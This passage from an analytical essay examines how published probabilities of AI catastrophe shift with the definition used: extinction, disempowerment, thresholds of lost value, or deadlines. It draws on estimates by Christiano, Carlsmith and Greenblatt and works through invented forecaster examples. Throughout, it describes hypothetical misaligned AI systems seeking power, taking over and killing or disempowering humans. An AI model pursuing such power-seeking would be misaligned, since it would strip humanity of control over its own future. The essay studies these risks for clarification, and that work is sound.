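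Large language models may also repeat published estimates. Kauk put the general AI Impacts question to 241 of them in November 2026. Their median answer was 10%, the same as in the latest survey, and the middle 90% of their answers ran only from 3.5% to 15.8%. In 18% of their explanations, the models mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk thinks the models probably echo what people have written, and warns that they may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among humans. Someone who asks a chatbot about AI risk is unlikely to learn that the 10% may include futures in which people live comfortably under AI rule.

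### Outcomes that pass one test and fail another

The table applies four tests to five imagined futures, ignoring any deadlines. A "yes" means the future counts as bad under that test. The last column assumes that value is proportional to resources used well.

| Future | Extinction or severe disempowerment? | Fewer than 5,000 humans? | More than 10% killed within five years? | v below 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
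| Humans govern a happy, prosperous Earth and never leave it | no | no | no | yes |
| AI systems rule, keep humans comfortable on Earth and waste the rest of the universe | probably | no | no | yes |
| AI systems rule, keep humans comfortable and fill the galaxies with flourishing minds | probably | no | no | no |
| Over three centuries, flourishing digital minds replace humans, who have fewer and fewer children | yes | yes | no | no |
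| Terrorists use AI to make a virus that kills a billion people, and humanity recovers fully | no | no | yes | no |

The disagreement is clearest in the first and fourth futures, although a forecaster who cares only about humans would also put the fourth below 0.2.

Suppose a forecaster gives the first future a 30% chance, the next three 10% each and the virus 5%. She puts the remaining 35% on a future where humans keep control and achieve most of the attainable value without a catastrophe. If she counts comfortable AI rule as disempowerment, she should answer 30% to the AI Impacts question. She should put 10% on fewer than 5,000 survivors, 5% on mass death within five years, and 40% on v being below 0.2.

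The 30% and the 40% cover largely different risks, since only one future, with a probability of 10%, counts toward both. A policy that prevented every form of extinction and disempowerment could leave three quarters of her 40% in place.

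## How much the choice of definition changes the probability

The instruments differ in more than their thresholds, as this table shows.

| Instrument | Zero point | 100% mark | Threshold | Extra conditions | Cause | Time limit | Can anyone resolve it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's market | unstated | a positive Singularity, with CEV done correctly | 20% | existing humans avoid death and other awful fates, except in option L | any | closes in 2200 | only by judging v |
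| Bensinger's safety-research question | unstated | a similar world with a huge safety effort | "drastically less" | none | too little technical safety research | none | no |
| Bensinger's misalignment question | unstated | unstated | "drastically less" | none | AI systems not doing what their deployers intended | none | no |
| Survey by Clarke and colleagues | none | humanity's potential | extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of potential | none | how people develop, deploy or govern AI | none, or 50 years | only extinction |
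| Soares and Bensinger's categories | an empty universe | humanity's full potential | 95%, then described worlds | one of four scenarios | any | none | no |
| Forethought's thresholds | extinction with no valuable successor | the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go | 50% and 90% | none | any | none | no |
| AI Impacts, five categories | no net effect on humanity | none | "extremely bad" | HLMI exists | HLMI | the long run | only by judgement |
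| AI Impacts, direct questions | none | none | extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | none | AI advances, or loss of control | none, or 100 years | only extinction is clear |
| 2022 tournament | none | none | fewer than 5,000 people left, or more than 10% killed in five years | none | AI | 2100 | by counting people |
| Metaculus | none | none | the population falls by 10%, or by 95%, in five years | none | AI, in follow-up questions | 2100 | by counting people |

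No two rows of the table match in every column. If traders on Manifold and researchers in a survey gave different probabilities, the difference might come from the threshold, but it might also come from the cause the question specified, the deadline or the people answering. Forecasters who answered several versions of the question provide better evidence, because at least the person stays the same.

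### Christiano's separate figures

People kept asking Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, how likely a really bad outcome from AI was. After people misinterpreted some numbers he had quoted on a podcast, he wrote a post in 2023 answering several versions of the question.

He put the probability of AI takeover at 22%. He defined takeover as AI systems governing the world without sharing our values or caring much about helping us. He gave 15 of those percentage points to systems that humans build and 7 to later systems that AI builds. He put a 20% probability on most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% probability on humanity irreversibly messing up its future within the same ten years.

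These outcomes overlap, and Christiano gave enough detail to separate them.

| What happens | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takes over and most humans die | 11% |
| AI takes over and most humans survive | 11% |
| Most humans die without a takeover, for example in a more destructive war | 9% |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% |
| None of these | 54% |

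The split of the takeovers is slightly rough, since some deaths could come after the ten years are up. But the table shows that the same beliefs can produce a headline figure of 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%. One reader of the post, whose own figure was 80 to 90%, had thought Christiano's was nearer 20% than 50%. After seeing the 46%, the reader realized that the two of them disagreed less than it had seemed.

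None of Christiano's figures is a probability that v falls below some number. He wrote that a takeover need not produce an objectively terrible future, but he counted every takeover as irreversibly messing up because humanity would have given up control of its destiny. The 54% could also include disappointing futures, such as one in which society keeps control and avoids every disaster but achieves only 10% of attainable value.

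He warned that his numbers were best guesses with "0.5 significant figures", and that he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% another. With that much noise, the difference between 20% and 22% is meaningless, but the difference between 22% and 46% is more informative because the 46% covers everything in the 22% plus two further kinds of disaster.

Another commenter gave 24% for takeover, 31% for doom of any kind, and 15 to 20% for everyone dying. They put 36% on things turning out fine and 33% on a future that fitted none of these categories. Counting every outcome that isn't fine as doom would give 64%, about twice the commenter's own figure. In surveys that offer only good and bad outcomes, respondents have to assign that remaining third to one or the other.

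### Carlsmith's last step

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, kept the loss of control and the loss of value apart by making them consecutive steps in an argument. Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, considered AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works. He estimated the probability of six claims about the period up to 2070, each on the assumption that the previous ones are true:

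- It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
- There are strong incentives to do so (80%).
- It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use (40%).
- Some of the systems in use do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage (65%).
- This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
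- The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the first four probabilities gives a 13.5% chance of the trillion-dollar damage. Including the fifth gives a 5.4% chance of disempowerment, and including the sixth gives an overall estimate of 5.1%. In May 2022 he raised that estimate to more than 10%.

For Carlsmith, then, disempowerment and existential catastrophe are nearly the same event, so it hardly matters which one a survey asks about. A reader who accepted all his estimates except the last, and gave only a 50% chance that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, would put the probability of disempowerment at 5.4% but that of existential catastrophe at 2.7%.

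Carlsmith gives several reasons why someone might be that optimistic. Intelligent systems might all end up wanting similar things, perhaps because those things are objectively right. The AI systems that take over might also be conscious and happy, or partly aligned with us. He doubts that intelligence alone leads to good goals. If people program an AI to lose at chess, making it smarter won't make it see that it ought to win, or that it ought to help the poor. He finds some of the other reasons harder to assess, and admits that he hasn't thought much about the 95%.

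Carlsmith's sixth claim covers only disempowerment that humans didn't intend. People might one day knowingly decide to share power with conscious and cooperative AI systems, and he thinks this may be the right path. The same distribution of power could then be a catastrophe or a success depending on how it came about. A survey question that mentions only "permanent disempowerment" leaves unclear whether respondents should include disempowerment that people choose.

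The 95% also depends on what "disempowerment" means. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes three senses of the word and argues that many of them could fall well short of existential catastrophe. Suppose that under a weaker sense, the fifth claim has a probability of 80% instead of 40%. Many of the added cases would be harmless, so the sixth might drop from 95% to 47.5%. The product of the two is still 38%, so the final 5.1% doesn't change. But anyone who reported only the probability of disempowerment would now give 10.8%, double the earlier figure.

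Carlsmith didn't think his claims were precise enough for prediction markets. With low and high guesses for each step, his overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. His choice of definition for the last step matters far less than that uncertainty. The definition would matter more for someone who expected a takeover but had no idea what the AI systems would want.

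### Takeover, death and lost value

Yudkowsky and Soares predict in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would kill everyone. Ryan Greenblatt expects fewer deaths. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which he wrote for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, he guesses that if misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power, about 50% of people die on average, and humanity goes extinct in about 25% of cases.

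Most of the extinction risk in his estimate, about 15 percentage points, comes from the chance that AI systems building factories and power plants as fast as they can might boil the oceans or take the planet apart, killing everyone as a side effect. He adds roughly 4% for AI systems that want people dead and 5% for deaths during the takeover itself.

Greenblatt doesn't go higher because keeping people alive would take very few resources. It would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AI systems would eventually control. An AI that cared about us only slightly might do it, and so might one that expected to meet aliens who would reward it for doing so. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that AI systems would have some small motive of this kind. He allows a 20% chance that it wouldn't be enough, for example because the systems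 were competing too fiercely to give up any resources.

In this argument, people survive because keeping them alive takes a tiny share of resources, so their survival doesn't imply that much of the attainable value is achieved. If people live comfortably on a billionth of the resources, AI systems waste the rest, and value scales linearly with resources, then v is about one billionth. Under those assumptions, three quarters of the takeovers Greenblatt considers would count as acceptable if the threshold were avoiding extinction, but none would if it were 20% of attainable value. Greenblatt does expect the future to be much less good after a takeover, though he gives no value fraction.

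Even Greenblatt's estimates of deaths depend on how death is defined. He counts someone as dead if an AI rewires their brain without consent so that they approve of it, but not if they agree to live on as a digital mind. A census of living human bodies would count the first person as alive and the second as dead.

In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin agrees with parts of this approach but expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. He argues that humans would fight back, so industrial growth is unlikely to kill them without a conflict. An average death toll can't show this disagreement, because an average of 50% could mean that half of humanity dies in every takeover or that everyone dies in half of them.

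In a 2026 forum discussion, a commenter put the probability of AI takeover within ten years at about 35% and mostly agreed with Greenblatt about what would follow. Together, those views imply a roughly 9% chance that such a takeover happens and leads to extinction. The commenter could give either number as the probability of "doom", depending on whether the word means takeover or extinction.

William MacAskill's figures are even further apart. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* quotes him as giving a 2.6% probability that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. He gives perhaps 8% to people using AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways in the near future. If these outcomes don't overlap, their probabilities total about 11%.

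He adds that extinction accounts for less than half of the value he expects humanity to lose. If v is never negative, his estimates in *Better Futures* put the chance of falling below Forethought's 50% threshold at over 80%, so the 11% alone makes him look more optimistic than he is.

Some respondents also define disempowerment by what happens to human values. In February 2026, 59 people about to attend a summit on existential risk gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, and noted that this might not make the future bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences kept a major influence, even if no present-day humans were around. A third counted only futures in which few or none of our values survive. Three people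 who expected the same future could therefore have given three different probabilities.

Christiano still separates loss of control from death. In September 2026, when he joined OpenAI's board, he wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects humanity to "permanently lose control of it". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes him as adding that, in this case, "most people could die". He expects the loss of control but only says that mass death could follow, so a headline probability of doom would depend on which of the two outcomes counts as doom.

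### Severity, deadlines and assumptions

The 2022 tournament gives a rough idea of how much severity matters. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* reports that experts gave a median probability of 12% for an AI catastrophe and 3% for extinction, while superforecasters gave 2% and 0.4%. The medians are four to five times higher for the milder catastrophe than for extinction. They are six to eight times higher for experts than for superforecasters, so the choice of forecaster matters at least as much here as the choice of definition.

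People also disagree widely when given the same wording. Kauk calculates that answers from the 1,321 researchers who responded to the general AI Impacts question in 2023 had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. Different readings of "disempowerment" may explain some of this spread, but surely not all of it.

Adding a deadline can also roughly halve the probability that respondents give. Clarke and colleagues asked about an existential catastrophe due to AI at any time, and then about one within 50 years. The mean estimate fell from 0.23 to 0.12 and the median from 0.10 to 0.05.

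The probability also depends on whether the deadline applies to the disaster or to the moment when it becomes unavoidable. One forecaster gave a 28% chance that AI developments before 2030 would "seal our fate", but acknowledged that the resulting extinction might not be complete until 2050. A survey question about whether humans will be extinct in 2030 would miss nearly all of that risk. The problem is worse for questions about value, because people could lose most of the attainable value in a single year and then spend billions of years without it.

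Assumptions about how people will react can also change the probability. Christiano said he would perhaps give a 50% chance of takeover if the world made no policy effort to avoid it, compared with 22% given realistic efforts. He added that he wasn't sure what "no effort" meant and thought this was a serious ambiguity.

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard talk about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They used the AI Impacts wording but asked respondents to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median rose from the 40 to 60% range to the 60 to 80% range. The median among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 was 5%.

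The added assumption probably explains only a small part of that gap. Going from 22% to 50% multiplies Christiano's odds by about 3.5. If the assumption multiplied the odds of a researcher who answered 5% by the same factor, the new answer would be about 16%, far below 50%. Kestin and Soares point out that their audience chose to attend an event with a provocative title and picked from seven ranges instead of typing a number, and that AI had advanced considerably in the two years between the surveys.

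### Two forecasters who change places

In this invented example, only the definition changes. Suppose the future has six possible outcomes, and two forecasters assign them these probabilities.

| Outcome | v | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 40% | 10% |
| AI systems rule, and humans live on in comfort | 0.01% | 2% | 35% |
| Humans keep control but waste most of their opportunities | 10% | 2% | 25% |
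| Humans keep control and do moderately well | 30% | 2% | 15% |
| Humans keep control and do very well | 60% | 4% | 10% |
| Humans keep control and do almost as well as possible | 97% | 50% | 5% |

A would look four times as worried as B in a survey about extinction, but less worried than B in a survey about the value of the future.

| What the survey asks for | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of extinction | 40% | 10% |
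| Probability of extinction or disempowerment | 42% | 45% |
| Probability that v is below 20% | 44% | 70% |
| Probability that v is below 50% | 46% | 85% |
| Probability that v is below 90% | 50% | 95% |
| Expected v | 0.52 | 0.18 |

A's probability of a bad outcome stays between 40% and 50%, while B's runs from 10% to 95%. The reason is that raising a threshold from s to t only affects the futures in between:

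P(v < t) − P(v < s) = P(s ≤ v < t)

A comes close to believing in the dichotomy and puts 90% of the probability on either extinction or the near-perfect future, leaving 10% for outcomes in between. B puts 85% on those intermediate outcomes.

The more pessimistic forecaster changes from A to B at a very low threshold. At 1%, A's probability of falling short is 42% and B's is 45%, and B remains more pessimistic at every higher threshold. So in this case, choosing between 20% and 50% matters less than deciding whether to count survival under AI rule as a success. For two other forecasters, the order might reverse at 80%.

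A and B should also support different policies. Eliminating the risk of extinction, while leaving the relative chances of the other five outcomes unchanged, would raise A's expected v from 0.52 to 0.86 and B's from 0.18 to 0.20. B should prefer a reform that turned every "moderately well" into "almost as well as possible", which would add about 0.10 to B's expected v but only 0.01 to A's. An opinion poll that classified A as a pessimist and B as an optimist would not explain why they want to spend money on different things.

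Forecasters can give similar probabilities of extinction but very different probabilities of doom. On a podcast, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave about 12% for doom and at least 9% for extinction by 2050. A commenter who disagreed with him gave 60% for doom and 10% for extinction by 2050. Extinction by that date accounts for at least three quarters of doom for Buterin and about a sixth for the commenter. A reader who saw only their extinction figures would think they agree. They may define "doom" differently, and the commenter may expect more disasters after 2050.

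### Which conversions are valid

A forecaster's answer to one question usually limits what their answer to another can be, but seldom determines it exactly. The table gives examples, assuming the forecaster's beliefs are consistent.

| The forecaster says | What follows |
|---|---|
| P(v ≥ 0.5) is 60% | P(v ≥ 0.2) is at least 60%, and P(v ≥ 0.9) is at most 60% |
| Extinction with no valuable successor has a probability of 10% | P(v < 0.2) is at least 10%, and could be 100% |
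| Extinction or disempowerment has a probability of 15% | Extinction has a probability of at most 15% |
| Catastrophe before 2070 has a probability of 5% | Catastrophe before 2100, or ever, has a probability of at least 5% |
| P(v ≥ 0.2) is 60%, and existing humans have a 70% chance of staying unharmed | The chance of both is between 30% and 60% |
| Expected v is 0.18, and v is never negative | P(v ≥ 0.2) is at most 90%, and P(v ≥ 0.5) is at most 36% |

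A higher threshold is never more likely to be reached than a lower one if both use the same 100% mark, because every future worth at least 50% is then also worth at least 20%. Forethought sets 100% at the best feasible future, while Yudkowsky sets it at a success without mistakes, which may be worth more. If the best feasible future is worth a fraction k of Yudkowsky's mark, Forethought's 50% threshold lies at 0.5k on his scale. For k = 0.8, that is 40%, twice his 20% threshold. If k is below 0.4, Forethought's 50% threshold is easier to reach than Yudkowsky's 20%.

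A forecaster's probability of a low v must be at least their probability of an extinction that leaves nothing valuable behind, but it can be lower than their total probability of extinction. For example, a forecaster could consistently put 10% on extinction and 0% on missing the 20% threshold if they think extinction would happen only through flourishing digital minds replacing humans. A probability of disempowerment places no limit on v without a further belief about what those in control would do.

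That further belief is what Carlsmith's last step supplies. In general, for a takeover T,

P(v < t) = P(v < t given T) × P(T) + P(v < t given no T) × P(no T)

Suppose takeover has a 20% chance, and the share of attainable value achieved, v, falls below 0.2 in 95% of takeovers and in 30% of other futures. The probability that v falls below 0.2 is then 19% + 24% = 43%, and more than half of that comes from futures without a takeover. Readers of surveys about AI risk often leave out those futures. That may be reasonable for extinction, if little besides takeover could cause it, but it hardly ever is when the threshold for v is high.

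Medians from a group are harder to combine than one person's answers, because the ratio of two medians can differ from the ratio most members would give. The tournament experts' medians were 3% for extinction and 12% for catastrophe, a ratio of one quarter. The same medians would result if one expert gave 1% for extinction and 12% for catastrophe, a second gave 3% and 4%, and a third gave 30% and 40%. Yet the second and third experts would both think that three quarters of AI catastrophes would be extinctions.

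### What a well-specified question would state

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has put the probability of AI doom at 10 to 20%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) also quotes him as saying that anyone who gives such estimates is "really just making a wild guess". He may be right, but even a wild guess is easier to interpret if readers know what is being guessed. Readers can't tell from "10 to 20%" alone whether he means extinction or any loss of control, by when, or after how much effort to prevent it.

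A question about value needs to fix every column of the opening table, as well as whose values respondents should use and what they should assume about people's reaction to AI. One version might be:

*Judge futures by the values you think you would hold after long reflection. Set human extinction with no morally valuable successor at 0%, and the best future that humanity could still realistically reach at 100%. Taking into account the efforts you expect people to make to prevent it, what is the probability that by the end of 2100, the use or behaviour of AI will have made it almost certain that the future's value stays below 20%?*

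In this wording, the deadline applies to the point of no return, not to the loss itself. The wording includes misuse of AI as well as misalignment, and leaves out losses that would have happened anyway. "Realistically" and "almost certain" are still vague. A surveyor could replace the first with a percentile, as Forethought does, and the second with a figure such as 95%, but each addition makes respondents more likely to skip the instructions.

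Adding a second threshold would help with forecasters like B, but asking who survives and who is in control would help with all forecasters, because the other surveys depend on those facts. The grid below applies these two questions to the forecaster who expected a 30% chance that humans would live happily on Earth and never leave it, and a 10% chance that flourishing digital minds would gradually replace them.

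| | v below 20% | v at least 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Humans are extinct | 0% | 10% |
| Humans survive without control | 10% | 10% |
| Humans survive and keep control | 30% | 40% |

Her probability of extinction is the sum of the top row, 10%. The top two rows add up to 30% for extinction or disempowerment, and the left column adds up to 40% for missing the 20% threshold. Someone who thinks the gradual replacement was not a disaster can subtract its 10% from the extinction figure without asking her anything else.

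Such a grid needs six numbers instead of one, and it still doesn't show whether the 30% in the bottom left corner is for futures worth 19% of attainable value or almost none. Its columns would also be as hard to resolve as any other question about v.
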